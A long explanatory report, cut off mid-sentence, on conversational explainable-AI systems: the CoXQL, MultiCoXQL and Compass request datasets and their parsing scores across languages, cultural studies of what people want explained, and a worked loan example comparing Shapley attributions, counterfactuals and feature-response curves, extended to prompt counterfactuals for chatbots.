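| Local explanation | 3 | A feature attribution, a written rationale or the most influential training examples | Why do you predict instance 2451? |
| Perturbation | 3 | An altered text, such as a counterfactual or one designed to fool the model | How would you flip the prediction for id 23? |
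| Data | 5 | Texts, counts, labels, common words or similar texts | What are the most frequent keywords in the data? |
| Modification | 3 | A corrected label, or a model that has learned or unlearned a text | Can you unlearn id 530 from the model? |
| Meta | 5 | Descriptions of the system, its operations, the data, the model or technical terms | Tell me a bit more about what I can do here. |
| Filter | 6 | A subset of the texts, such as those containing a certain word | Part of other requests |
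| Logic | 2 | A combination of operations or filters | Part of other requests |

Many of these are not strictly explanation requests. For example, some users instruct the model to unlearn a text, and others explore the data by asking for the most frequent keywords.

The dataset also gives each request a single gold parse, even when the request is ambiguous. "Why do you predict instance 2451?" is labeled as a request for a feature attribution and "Clarify id 5678 with a reason." as a request for a written rationale, but a person could type either sentence and want either explanation. A parser that asked the user which they meant would get no credit.

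### Who wrote the requests?

Wang and colleagues first took existing pairs of questions and parses from the explainers InterroLang and LLMCheckup, keeping those whose questions were understandable and matched their parses. They then wrote new pairs for all the main operations, imitating how people phrased questions in InterroLang's user study. Finally, they had ChatGPT rephrase the questions to enlarge the dataset.

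The researchers told ChatGPT to reword each question without changing its parse, but it sometimes changed the parse too. For example, when it reworded "Why do you predict instance id 31 using input gradient?", it changed the parse so that the system would list one feature instead of all of them. The researchers reviewed the results and corrected 82 pairs by hand. Three of the researchers annotated the data and agreed closely, with a score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

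Because of this origin, the number of pairs for an intent doesn't reflect how often people make that request. CoXQL includes more pairs for operations with many slots because these are harder to parse. It can only be used to test whether a system parses requests correctly. Counts of what people ask have to come from real dialogues, like those about the Titanic model.

Some of the requests don't sound like what a user would type. One intent, `domain`, covers technical terms that the system's other operations don't explain. Its sample request begins "Can you clarify terms or concepts that are relevant to the domain", which restates the intent's definition as a question. Real users name the concept they don't understand. In *Conversational Explanations*, people asked "What is a deep learning model?", and 87 of the questions in its 40 conversations were about general concepts like this. Wang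 and colleagues expect such questions to be common in practice, so it matters that the sample requests resemble them.

The closest thing to a test on real requests came before CoXQL, when Feldhus and colleagues tested InterroLang's parsers on questions that participants had asked in their user study. The best parser got between 79% and 84% of these right, depending on which model the questions were about, compared with 73% of the questions that the researchers had written. The participants' questions were apparently no harder to parse, but this may be because InterroLang offered users ready-made questions that they could edit.

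### Requests that have no label

Wang and colleagues compiled their list of intents from four existing explainers, research on what users need, and a survey of methods for interpreting language models. Five of the 23 main operations, including `domain` and all three modifications, did not exist in any of the four explainers. They see the list as what a conversational explainer should be able to handle.

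None of the 31 intents in CoXQL is for unsupported requests, so a parser can get a perfect score on the dataset without ever recognizing a question that the system can't answer.

CoXQL's most surprising gap is that it has no intent for what-if questions, although Titanic users asked "what if" almost as often as "why" and TalkToModel supports such questions. For example, a user might ask what the model would predict if a tweet said "unkind" instead of "ugly". The closest operation generates a counterfactual, but it selects the change itself, so the user can't specify that word swap. The counterfactual operation also has no slot for the outcome the user expected. If someone asks why a remark counts as a question rather than an instruction, the parser can't record "instruction" as the expected outcome.

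Requests for sources, which chatbot users make more often than other explanation requests, also fit CoXQL's intents poorly. One operation finds influential training examples and another describes the dataset, but neither produces a document that supports a particular claim. CoXQL has no intent for questions about why an organization uses the system.

Wang and colleagues excluded requests for analyses of a network's internal circuits because these analyses need pictures more than text. They acknowledge that they also did not consider requests that chain several operations, although users might find these valuable. For example, a person who wants to know why the model called their post offensive and how to rewrite it would have to ask twice.

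For their household robots, Wachowiak and colleagues instead collected the questions first and then sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories, so a question that no existing method could answer still got a label. There is some evidence that the order matters. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compared interviews, focus groups and surveys, and varied when participants saw a list of explanation types. Interviewees who spoke freely before seeing the list named the highest number of distinct needs, almost 15 per person.

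### How well do parsers do in English?

The best exact-match score against the gold parses in the CoXQL paper is 93.81%, from Llama3-70B, the largest model tested. It used two-step multi-prompt parsing with template checks. With the same strategy, sqlcoder-7B, a much smaller model trained to write database queries, scored 88.50%. The simplest approach, copying the parse of the most similar example, scored 44.25%.

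The best parser had perfect scores on requests for predictions, altered texts and modifications. Its lowest score, 87.18, was for local explanations, the group that includes "Why do you predict instance 2451?" (The scores by group use F1, a different measure.) One reason is presumably that feature attribution has more options to get wrong, such as the method and the number of features, than most operations do.

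Exact match also marks a parser wrong for not following the dataset's conventions. The gold parse for "What are the most frequent keywords in the data?" is `keywords topk 1`, which returns a single keyword although the user asked for several. A parser that returned five would arguably serve the user better but would still be marked wrong. A very capable model could therefore score below 100% even if it interpreted every request correctly.

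The models in these tests, which include Llama 3 and the earlier Falcon and Pythia, are now old. The newest published score appears to be from October 2026, when Nguyen and colleagues reported that SimXAI chose the right function for 86% of 462 requests from CoXQL and a newer dataset called Compass. That score doesn't cover the details of the requests. Results for today's leading models are hard to find. These models would probably do much better, especially if their prompts explained the conventions, but this is a guess.

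### Translating the requests

CoXQL is entirely in English. Its builders suggested in 2024 that it could be translated into other languages, and in 2025 Wang and colleagues released MultiCoXQL, which adds German, Russian, Chinese and Telugu. Telugu, spoken in southern India, represents languages with relatively little text available to AI developers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated every request, and the parses stayed the same in all languages.

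Eight native speakers then checked the translations and corrected them where necessary. They found the Chinese and German versions better than the Telugu ones, and reported some instructive mistakes:

- In Russian, "gold labels", the term for the correct answers in a dataset, sometimes became golden stickers. The abbreviation NLP, for natural language processing, became the Russian abbreviation for neuro-linguistic programming, a kind of self-help.
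- In Chinese, an "item" in the dataset could turn into a piece of merchandise.
- In Telugu, "unlearn" has no equivalent, so Gemini used a word that means "forget".
- In German, "forgettable" once became "unvergesslich", which means unforgettable.

Native speakers can correct errors like these, but a request that makes sense only in English is harder to fix. One CoXQL user supposedly wants "a plain-English interpretation for id 201". When Gemini was asked to translate this into Russian, it treated it as an instruction and replied in English that it needed a text to interpret. Even a correct translation would be odd, because a Russian speaker has no obvious reason to want plain English.

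Translation can also create an ambiguity that the original didn't have. CoXQL has separate slot values for accuracy and precision, which are different measures of a model's performance, but Russian can use the same word, *tochnost*, for both. A Russian speaker who asks for the model's *tochnost* could mean either, and a good explainer should ask which. The dataset can't test for this, since each translated request keeps the single parse of its English original.

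The reviewers were also an unusual group of speakers, since all were proficient in English and had a background in computer science or computational linguistics. They could judge whether a translation was correct, but their task did not include writing what they themselves would have asked.

### Scores by language

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the 2025 tests. Both guided strategies use a grammar that allows only legal commands. The scores are *micro-F1*, explained below.

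| Strategy | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding | 63.71 | 68.14 | 59.29 | 69.03 | 63.72 |
| Multi-prompt parsing | 91.14 | 55.75 | 46.02 | 58.41 | 40.71 |
| Multi-prompt parsing with template checks | 94.69 | 57.52 | 48.67 | 64.60 | 42.48 |
| Guided multi-prompt parsing | 88.50 | 88.50 | 77.88 | 85.84 | 77.88 |

Multi-prompt parsing nearly always interprets requests correctly in English but usually fails in Telugu. Guided multi-prompt parsing closes most of that gap. Its English score is slightly lower, at 88.50 compared with 91.14, a difference of three test requests.

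The 50-point drop is more likely due to the model writing commands that don't exist, as models tend to do without a grammar, than to its poor Telugu. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation. With guided decoding, the same model did as well in Telugu as in English. German, which has plenty of training text, dropped almost as much as Telugu under multi-prompt parsing and scored the same as Telugu with guided decoding. In related tests, Wang and colleagues saw models label Chinese and Russian requests with the Chinese or Russian word for "importance" where the system needed the English one. These models may have fully understood the requests.

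Smaller models sometimes gained even more from the grammar. Phi4 (14 billion parameters) went from 14.16 to 77.88 in Telugu. But Llama3-8B reached only 51.33 in Telugu with guided multi-prompt parsing, so the strategy can't make up for every weakness in the model.

The embedding model that finds similar examples may cause part of the remaining difficulty. Copying the parse of the nearest example depends entirely on this model, and scored 44.25 in English but 25.66 in Telugu. Wang and colleagues also used the model to compare the translations with the English originals. When the native speakers corrected the Telugu training requests, their measured similarity to the English fell slightly, from 55% to 53%. Corrections should bring a translation closer in meaning to the original, so the measure is probably unreliable for Telugu.

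### Why the two papers' scores don't line up

The CoXQL paper reports exact match, while the MultiCoXQL paper reports micro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the cases, then combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that it finds. Depending on what counts as an answer, micro-F1 can give credit for a partly correct parse, unlike exact match, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

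The difference in measures doesn't fully explain the results, though. Both papers tested Llama3-8B on the English requests, with these outcomes:

| Strategy | CoXQL paper, exact match | MultiCoXQL paper, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding | 84.07 | 63.72 |
| Multi-prompt parsing | 67.26 | 88.50 |
| Multi-prompt parsing with template checks | 86.73 | 71.68 |

One score rises by 21 points and the other two fall by 20 and 15, so a more lenient measure doesn't explain the changes, because it would raise all three. Nearly all the scores in both papers also correspond to a whole number of requests out of 113, which suggests that both counted each request as right or wrong. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompts or the examples in them. The 2025 paper describes its English results as consistent with the earlier ones, but in the CoXQL paper, multi-prompt parsing without template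 checks usually did worse than guided decoding, not better.

This matters to anyone choosing a strategy for an English system, because the two papers support different strategies. The comparison between languages is more reliable, since it comes from one paper and the differences are much larger.

### When users supply their own text

In CoXQL and MultiCoXQL, users refer to a text by its number. This suits a researcher examining a dataset, but most people would want to paste in their own text. The same 2025 paper therefore introduced Compass, in which each request contains the text the user wants to discuss. If someone asks why the model considers "a dull and lifeless film" negative, the parser has to identify the intent and extract that phrase.

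The texts are film reviews, claims about COVID-19 and common-sense questions. Compass covers 11 intents in the same five languages. The researchers wrote ten English requests for each intent, had Gemini generate more in the same style, and discarded those that didn't fit. This gave 1,089 requests for training. The 109 test requests were written by people who were told to imagine they were using an explainer. The instructions also listed what the explainer could do, so the writers were choosing from those options.

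The next table compares Qwen2.5-72B with mBERT, an older multilingual model several hundred times smaller. The prompt for Qwen2.5 included a few examples. The researchers trained mBERT either on the English requests alone or on both English and translated requests.

| Task and model | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Identifying the intent* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.63 | 54.55 | 80.91 | 86.36 | 77.27 |
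| mBERT, English training only | 87.27 | 60.91 | 63.64 | 52.73 | 41.82 |
| mBERT, plus 10% of the translations | 90.00 | 76.36 | 73.64 | 80.00 | 67.27 |
| mBERT, plus all the translations | 91.82 | 86.36 | 92.73 | 86.36 | 84.55 |
| *Extracting the user's text* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.09 | 45.45 | 77.27 | 86.36 | 36.36 |
| mBERT, English training only | 79.74 | 62.22 | 68.82 | 64.54 | 40.38 |
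| mBERT, plus 10% of the translations | 80.13 | 80.32 | 75.49 | 78.32 | 80.72 |
| mBERT, plus all the translations | 85.11 | 92.99 | 79.35 | 83.65 | 85.16 |

Extracting Telugu text was the hardest task for the large language models. The researchers tested three models with four kinds of prompt, and the best score was Qwen2.5's 36.36. Some models replaced the user's words or copied only part of the passage. These errors matter because the system would then explain its prediction for a text that the user never submitted.

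Qwen2.5 was much worse at identifying intents in Chinese than in Telugu, which is strange because the model comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Poor Chinese is unlikely to be the cause. The model may have written its labels in Chinese, the error that the researchers observed with the word for "importance".

Adding 10% of the translations, about 109 requests, to mBERT's training data raised its Telugu score from 42 to 67 for intents and from 40 to 81 for extraction. With all the translations, this small model beat Qwen2.5 at both tasks in Telugu. A developer with a fixed list of intents might therefore gain more from translating a few hundred examples than from using a larger model.

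These gains may be overstated for two reasons. Gemini translated both the training and test requests, so mBERT may partly have learned Gemini's way of writing Telugu, which could differ from that of people who write it every day. The comparison on extraction may also favour mBERT, which labels a text word by word and so may get credit for finding most of a passage, whereas the large models' scores suggest that they had to get the whole passage right.

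### Requests that people wrote in their own language

MultiCoXQL and Compass show whether a parser can handle a question in Telugu, but English writers came up with the questions, so the datasets don't show what Telugu speakers want explained. Collections of explanation requests that people wrote in a language other than English are hard to find, at least in the English-language research literature.

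*Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024), a German survey, asked 84 people about the three programs they had used most recently and let them answer in German or English. The researchers asked what had confused or frustrated people rather than directly asking whether they wanted explanations, because earlier studies had found that people tend to say yes to that question. They found 315 needs for explanation in the answers. For example, one person wanted to know how to quote a group message and reply to it.

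The survey covered mostly messengers, office software, websites and similar programs, so it provides little evidence about AI. To protect participants' privacy, Droste and colleagues published the category of each need for explanation but not the original answers, which are available to other researchers on request. Anyone comparing how German and English speakers phrase such questions would need to request those answers first.

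Other studies have an international sample but only one language. The 100 people who wrote questions for Wachowiak and colleagues' robots lived in 18 countries, including 17 people in South Africa and eight in Poland, but they all had to be fluent in English and answered a questionnaire in English. Biswas and Lin likewise kept only the English conversations from their chatbot logs. Similar logs in other languages would be an obvious place to look for explanation requests, because the users had already chosen what to ask and how to ask it.

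### Do people in different cultures want different explanations?

Culture could affect what people ask even when they share a language. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, point to psychological studies in which people in countries such as the United States tended to explain behaviour by what is inside a person, such as beliefs or character. People in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited outside factors, such as social roles or economic circumstances. For example, some people would say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, and others would say because it is a nurse's duty.

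Most explanation methods describe what is inside the model. Peters and Carman suggest that many people might prefer an explanation that cites the system's task, a rule or what is normal for other users. For example, a learning app could explain that it recommended an exercise because it matches the app's estimate of the student's level, or because it suited most other students at that level. If Peters and Carman are right, the woman whom the Austrian phone company refused might ask which of her details had lowered her score, while someone elsewhere might ask which rule required the refusal.

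Peters and Carman present this as a hypothesis. They reviewed 206 user studies of explainable AI, published up to July 2022, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds of explanation. Like Miller's argument for human-like explanations, the hypothesis relies on studies of how people explain each other's behaviour, not a machine's. Peters and Carman point out that Miller, too, generalizes about "people" without limiting his claims to the populations that psychologists had studied.

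The review gives a clear picture of how little researchers had looked into the matter:

- In 93.7% of the studies, the authors showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond to explanations.
- Almost half the studies (48.1%) did not report which country or region their participants came from.
- Of the 107 that did, 81.3% had participants only from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, known as WEIRD countries. Another 10.3% had a mixed sample, and 8.4% had only participants from elsewhere.
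- Of the same 107, 70.1% stated at least one conclusion as if it applied to people or users in general.

Peters and Carman excluded papers not written in English, so they would have missed studies published only in Chinese or Japanese, for example. Their search also ended more than four years ago. Still, later cross-cultural studies of what people want explained seem to be rare. *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (2023) argues that many explainable AI systems ignore cultural differences, but it is a position paper and doesn't measure them.

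Comparing countries is feasible. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports an experiment with 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China. Each participant made 11 choices between two imaginary AI systems with different traits, in a medical, financial or educational setting. An experiment like this can show which traits people in each country value, but researchers have to choose the traits beforehand, so it would not reveal questions they hadn't thought of. Translating CoXQL has the same problem.

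## Which questions can attribution, counterfactual and feature-response methods answer?

A conversational explainer can interpret a request correctly and still give a poor answer, because the method it runs may not produce the information the user wants. For questions about a single prediction, the usual methods are feature attributions, counterfactuals and feature-response curves. All three run the model on altered versions of a case, but they alter it in different ways, so they answer different questions.

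### Two refused applicants

The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on the number of loans they already have (0 to 4) and the percentage of their payments that were on time (50 to 100):

Score = 40 + a(loans) + 0.5 × (on-time payment % − 80)

The adjustment a(loans) is −6 for no loans, −2 for one, 8 for two, 4 for three and −10 for four. The model therefore gives more points to people with a couple of loans than to people with no borrowing history or a lot of debt. Approval requires 43 points.

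All five loan counts are equally common, and the average on-time payment rate is 80%. The features are independent, meaning that knowing someone's loan count doesn't help you predict their payment record. The average adjustment for loans is −1.2, so the average score is 38.8.

Ana has no loans and Ben has four. Both made 70% of their payments on time. Ana scores 40 − 6 − 5 = 29 and Ben scores 40 − 10 − 5 = 25, so the lender refuses both.

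### Attribution divides up the gap from the average

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists invented to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are features and the earnings are the model's output. The contribution of feature i is:

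φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in the group S are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i also becomes known. The sum covers every group S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket weights the groups so that the result is the average change over all the orders in which the features could become known.

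Two features can be considered in only two orders. If nothing is known about Ana, her expected score is 38.8. It is 34 if only her loans are known, 33.8 if only her payment record is known, and 29 if both are. Learning about her loans first changes the expected score from 38.8 to 34, and learning about them second changes it from 33.8 to 29. The change is −4.8 either way, so her loans contribute −4.8. Her payment record contributes −5.0. Ben's loans contribute −8.8 and his payment record contributes −5.0.

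The contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average: 38.8 − 4.8 − 5.0 = 29. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy both it and two other properties: a missing feature gets a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more.

The proof doesn't settle what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models can't run with a blank, so something has to fill the gap. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared 24 algorithms and described the main options:

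- A *baseline* method fills the gap with a fixed value, such as zero.
- A *marginal* method uses values from randomly chosen cases and averages the results.
- A *conditional* method also averages over other cases, but only ones that match what is already known about this case.

These choices can change the answer a lot. Chen and colleagues give an example of a simple model that uses gender, with a baseline of zero. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if the developer codes men as 0, but contributes −10 if the developer codes men as 1, even though the model makes the same predictions either way. They also describe a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference.

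The choice of baseline also lets an explainer include the foil, the alternative that the user has in mind. Suppose Ana asks, "Why me, when you accepted my sister?" Her sister has two loans and an on-time rate of 80%, and scores 48. With the sister as the baseline, Ana's loans contribute −14 and her payment record −5. Her loans now matter almost three times as much as her payment record, which mattered slightly more when the baseline was the average score. Both answers are correct, so an explainer that lists "the most important features" should also give the baseline.

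An attribution doesn't include the score needed for approval, so Ana would get the same contributions whether approval took 30 points or 60. The attribution also doesn't show what would happen at any other specific value, such as one loan, because it averages over all of them.

### A counterfactual finds a small change that is enough

A counterfactual explanation answers a different kind of question, namely how little the input would have to change for the output to reach a target. The method looks for the input x′ that minimizes the distance d(x, x′) from the actual case x, subject to f(x′) reaching the target. For Ana and Ben, the target is a score of at least 43.

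*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applies this idea to automated decisions and EU data protection law. It discusses using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it and get a different one in future.

The table shows some changes that would bring Ana and Ben to exactly 43. It gives each change as a share of the feature's range, so one loan out of a possible four counts as 25%.

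| Change | Loans move by | Payment moves by | Sum of both | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes out two loans | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Ana raises on-time payment to 98% | 0% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Ana takes out one loan and reaches 90% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 47% |
| Ben pays off two loans | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben pays off one loan and reaches 78% | 25% | 16% | 41% | 30% |

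If only one feature may change, Ana's smallest change is to add loans, although her payment record made the larger contribution to her score. Ben has to reduce his loans, because even a 100% payment record would give him only 40 points, short of the 43 he needs. Loans lowered both their scores, so a negative contribution doesn't show whether someone needs more loans or fewer.

If both features may change, the smallest change depends on how the developer measures distance. If the developer adds up the changes in the two features, the smallest change for Ana is two new loans. With straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares, it is one new loan and a better payment record. Neither measure is more correct, and a user who sees only one suggestion won't know there was a close alternative.

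*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) instead calls an explanation minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. Changing only Ana's loans and changing only her payment record both qualify, so one decision can have several correct explanations.

A counterfactual changes some features and keeps the rest fixed. It doesn't show how much each feature contributed or what happens beyond the suggested value. A third loan would bring Ana back down to 39, although she might reasonably assume that if two loans are good, three are better.

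### A feature-response curve varies one feature

Ana needs a feature-response curve to see how a third loan would change the model's output. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves as individual conditional expectation curves. The curve for a feature plots the model's output f(z, x_rest) as z runs through the feature's possible values and x_rest, the applicant's other features, stays fixed.

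| Loans | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 70% on-time payment | 29 | 33 | 43 | 39 | 25 |

Ana and Ben share this curve because they have the same payment record. Ana is at the left end and Ben at the right, so each one's score would rise as their number of loans moved toward two.

The curve doesn't show how much a feature contributed. If an applicant's on-time payment rate is exactly 80%, it contributes nothing to the score, because it matches the average. But the payment curve is as steep for this applicant as for Ana, and another 10 percentage points would add 5 points to the score. To calculate a contribution from the curve, you would also need to know how common each value is and whether the features interact.

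Goldstein and colleagues drew a separate curve for each case to show when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. The older *partial dependence plot* shows only the average of these curves. In one of their simulations, a feature raised the outcome for half the cases and lowered it for the rest, so the average was almost flat and the feature appeared not to matter. They found a similar pattern in a model of Boston house prices, where the predicted price rose with the age of the homes in areas where homes had more rooms and fell in areas where they had fewer.

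Liao and colleagues suggest partial dependence plots for what-if questions in their guide to help design teams match questions with methods. These plots suit questions about applicants in general. Someone who asks "what if *I* were older?" needs a curve computed for their own case, or just a new prediction with a different age.

Interactions also make it risky to add effects read from separate curves. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, some cases have two features that would each lower the outcome by 5 if changed alone. Adding these effects gives −10, but changing both together leaves the outcome unchanged. The credit model has no interactions, so Ben can safely add the 14 points for paying off one loan to the 4 points for a better payment record.

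Keeping everything else fixed can also produce cases that don't exist. A curve for age might include a 20-year-old with 15 years of employment. The model will give this person a score, but its training data included no one like them, so the score may be meaningless.

### Why an attribution doesn't show which way to move

Suppose the lender deducted 34 points instead of 10 for a fourth loan. Ana would still score 29, and she would still be approved if she had two loans. But the average adjustment for loans would fall to −6, the same as Ana's own, so her loans would contribute zero. The new deduction for people with four loans would change her explanation but not what she could do to get approved.

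Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are *complete* (the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output) and *linear* (roughly, features that don't interact get the same contributions as they would on their own). SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, the method InterroLang uses.

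Someone might look only at a feature's contribution and guess whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Their guesses have two success rates, one for models in which the output would rise and one for models in which it would fall. The theorem shows that the rates they can guarantee never add up to more than 100%, a total they could also achieve by flipping a coin.

The proof works much like the change to Ana's fourth loan. For any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution, there is a model that has both, because the model's behaviour far from the applicant can be adjusted until the average gives that contribution. The model must be flexible enough for this, as neural networks generally are. In a linear model, by contrast, you can work out the direction of a feature's effect from its contribution if you also know the feature's average. Ana's payment record is 10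 percentage points below average and contributes −5, so each additional percentage point adds half a point.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attributions usually work in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which would raise the output more, a small increase in a feature or a small decrease. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

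People do use attributions this way. In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. But Ana's case shows that a feature can have a contribution of zero and still have a large effect.

The remedy is to test the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reliably checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a group of ten features could take about 20,000 runs. Testing a single feature takes far fewer. A feature-response curve tests a feature this way, and Ana's curve for loans took five runs.

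### Questions against methods

The table shows how fully each method answers the questions people ask. "Full" means the explanation contains the answer, provided the user knows what it compares or holds fixed.

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Feature-response curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did I get this score? | Full: divides up the gap from the average or another baseline | Partial: names a difference that mattered, but not how much each feature contributed | No: shows what changes would do, not what made up the score |
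| Which features mattered most? | Full, for this prediction only | No: the smallest change may involve a less important feature | No: a feature with a steep curve can contribute nothing |
| Which way should I move this feature? | No: the sign reflects a comparison with other people | Partial: covers only the features it changes, up to the suggested value | Full, if the other features stay fixed |
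| What should I change? | No: it has no target | Full for the model's decision, though the change may be impractical | Partial: finds single changes, but combining them is risky |
| What if this were different? | No: it doesn't test a specific change | Partial: works only if the user asks about the suggested change | Full for one feature, but not for several at once |
| Why wasn't I approved? | Partial: explains the gap from the average, unless the baseline is an approved case | Full: shows a difference between refusal and approval | Partial: shows whether one feature alone could have been enough |
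| How sure are you? | No: the contributions add up even when the prediction is wrong | No: a near miss isn't the same as an uncertain prediction | No: it plots predictions, not errors |
| What data did you learn from? | No: it may use a sample of the data but doesn't describe it | No: it describes changes to one case | No: it describes one case |
| What is your source? | No: it scores a late payment without showing who reported it | No: it takes the applicant's record as given | No: it takes the applicant's record as given |
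| Is it fair? | Partial: may reveal that the model uses a sensitive feature or a stand-in for one | Partial: can test whether changing a sensitive feature reverses the decision, but may miss stand-ins | Partial: shows how the score responds to a sensitive feature, but may miss stand-ins |

No method answers every question, and each leaves different ones unanswered. Xuan and colleagues compared SHAP, counterfactuals and feature-response curves on four of these questions and reached similar conclusions, but they also count curves as able to answer "What should I change?" This assumes that the effects of several changes add up, which is true of Ana and Ben's lender but not of models in general.

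Three rows contain only "No" because their questions, like the refused customer's "How do you know?", can't be answered from the relationship between a model's inputs and its output. For example, Xuan and colleagues' credit model was right 73% of the time, but SHAP would divide its wrong scores among the inputs in the same way as its correct ones. Liao and colleagues' guide recommends performance figures and uncertainty estimates for questions about reliability, and documentation for questions about data. To find out who reported a late payment, an applicant needs the lender's records.

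Questions about fairness are harder to classify. A marginal attribution shows whether the model uses a sensitive feature directly, but not whether it relies on a stand-in, as the Titanic model could by using ticket class in place of income. A conditional attribution can give the sensitive feature some of the credit for a stand-in's effect, which Chen and colleagues suggest may help to detect indirect reliance on a protected characteristic. But conditional attribution also made body mass index look important in a model that never used it, so a high score may not mean that the model treats anyone differently. None of these methods compares error rates between groups or determines which differences are unjust.

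The law may also affect which method is suitable. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Goethals and colleagues quote, gives people a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken" when certain high-risk systems affect them badly. An attribution seems to fit that wording better than a counterfactual, since Ana's smallest one-feature change leaves out her payment record, which lowered her score most. But an attribution alone wouldn't tell her how to get approved.

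### A change that works on the model may not work in life

A counterfactual can be correct about the model and still be bad advice. The simplest case is a counterfactual that alters a feature nobody can change, such as past emergency visits in Liao and colleagues' hospital system.

Other features can change, but too slowly to be useful. Ana's alternative to borrowing is to raise her on-time payment rate from 70% to 98%. If that rate covers her whole history and she has made 100 payments, she would need 1,400 more on-time payments in a row. Ben's combined option requires only 37 such payments, plus paying off a loan. As a share of the range, Ana's change is only about three and a half times as large as the payment part of Ben's, so the distance measure badly understates the difference in effort.

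Features also affect each other in the real world. Ana's counterfactual assumes her payment record stays the same when she takes out two loans. If she struggles with the repayments, her on-time rate will fall and she may still miss the target. Chen and colleagues similarly note that marginal Shapley values describe the effect of changing the model's input numbers rather than the things those numbers represent.

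Even if Ana gets her 43 points, she may be no more likely to repay. People with two loans may have done well in the past because other lenders had already checked them. If so, borrowing more would improve her score without making her a safer customer. The counterfactual correctly answers "What would make the model approve me?" An applicant who wants to become more creditworthy, like the clinicians who wanted safer patients, is asking about causes in the world, and a prediction model alone can't answer that question. Goethals and colleagues complain that researchers sometimes confuse what caused a system's output with what people can do about it.

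### What changes when the output is text

Chatbots return text instead of a score, and often give different text for the same prompt. To apply these methods, researchers have to turn the text into something measurable, and what they choose to measure determines what the explanation is about.

*Token attribution* estimates how much each word or piece of a word in the prompt affected the answer. TokenSHAP, for example, uses Shapley values and needs no access to the model's internals. A user could learn that the word "children" in a question about medicine strongly affected the reply. But as with Ana's loans, the score doesn't show what the chatbot would have written if the user had put "adults" instead.

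A *prompt counterfactual*, which Goethals and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is a minimal set of words or sentences whose removal changes some characteristic of the output, such as its political leaning. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the prompt several times, have a separate classifier rate each output, and combine the ratings into one score.
2. If the score is above a chosen threshold, hide each word in turn and repeat the first step.
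3. Record every word whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
4. Test combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, until there are enough explanations or time runs out.

In the simplest example, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote 100 responses to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average. Without "horrible", the average became positive, although many stories were still negative. The word therefore explains why the stories tended to be negative, but it may not explain why the particular story a user received was negative.

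The other explanations were often less intuitive. For one headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, a small model called OLMo wrote articles that the classifier rated as right-leaning in eight runs out of ten. Hiding the word "Trump" reduced the count to zero, but hiding the word "to" reduced it to one. A user who asked why the article leaned right would probably not be satisfied with an explanation that pointed to the word "to", even if it were accurate.

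Some of these explanations may be due to chance. One prompt led to toxic text in 6 of 100 runs, and the threshold was 5. If 6% is the true rate, repeating the test with the same prompt would give a result below 5 about 28% of the time, so a word that made no difference could easily be counted as an explanation. The explanations listed for this prompt reduced the count to 0 or 1, which is harder to attribute to chance.

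The words also appear to matter beyond the original prompts. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that most often explained right-leaning articles and found new headlines containing them. OLMo's articles for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms reduced the figure to 31.4%.

A prompt counterfactual can't explain what a model does by default. If a chatbot leans the same way whatever the user types, a search for a prompt change that alters the lean will find nothing. That result would at least suggest that the cause is in the model.

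### Which tool mattered?

AI agents can use tools such as calculators and web search, so users may want to know which tool an answer depended on. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies the Shapley formula with tools in place of features. The value of a set of tools S is:

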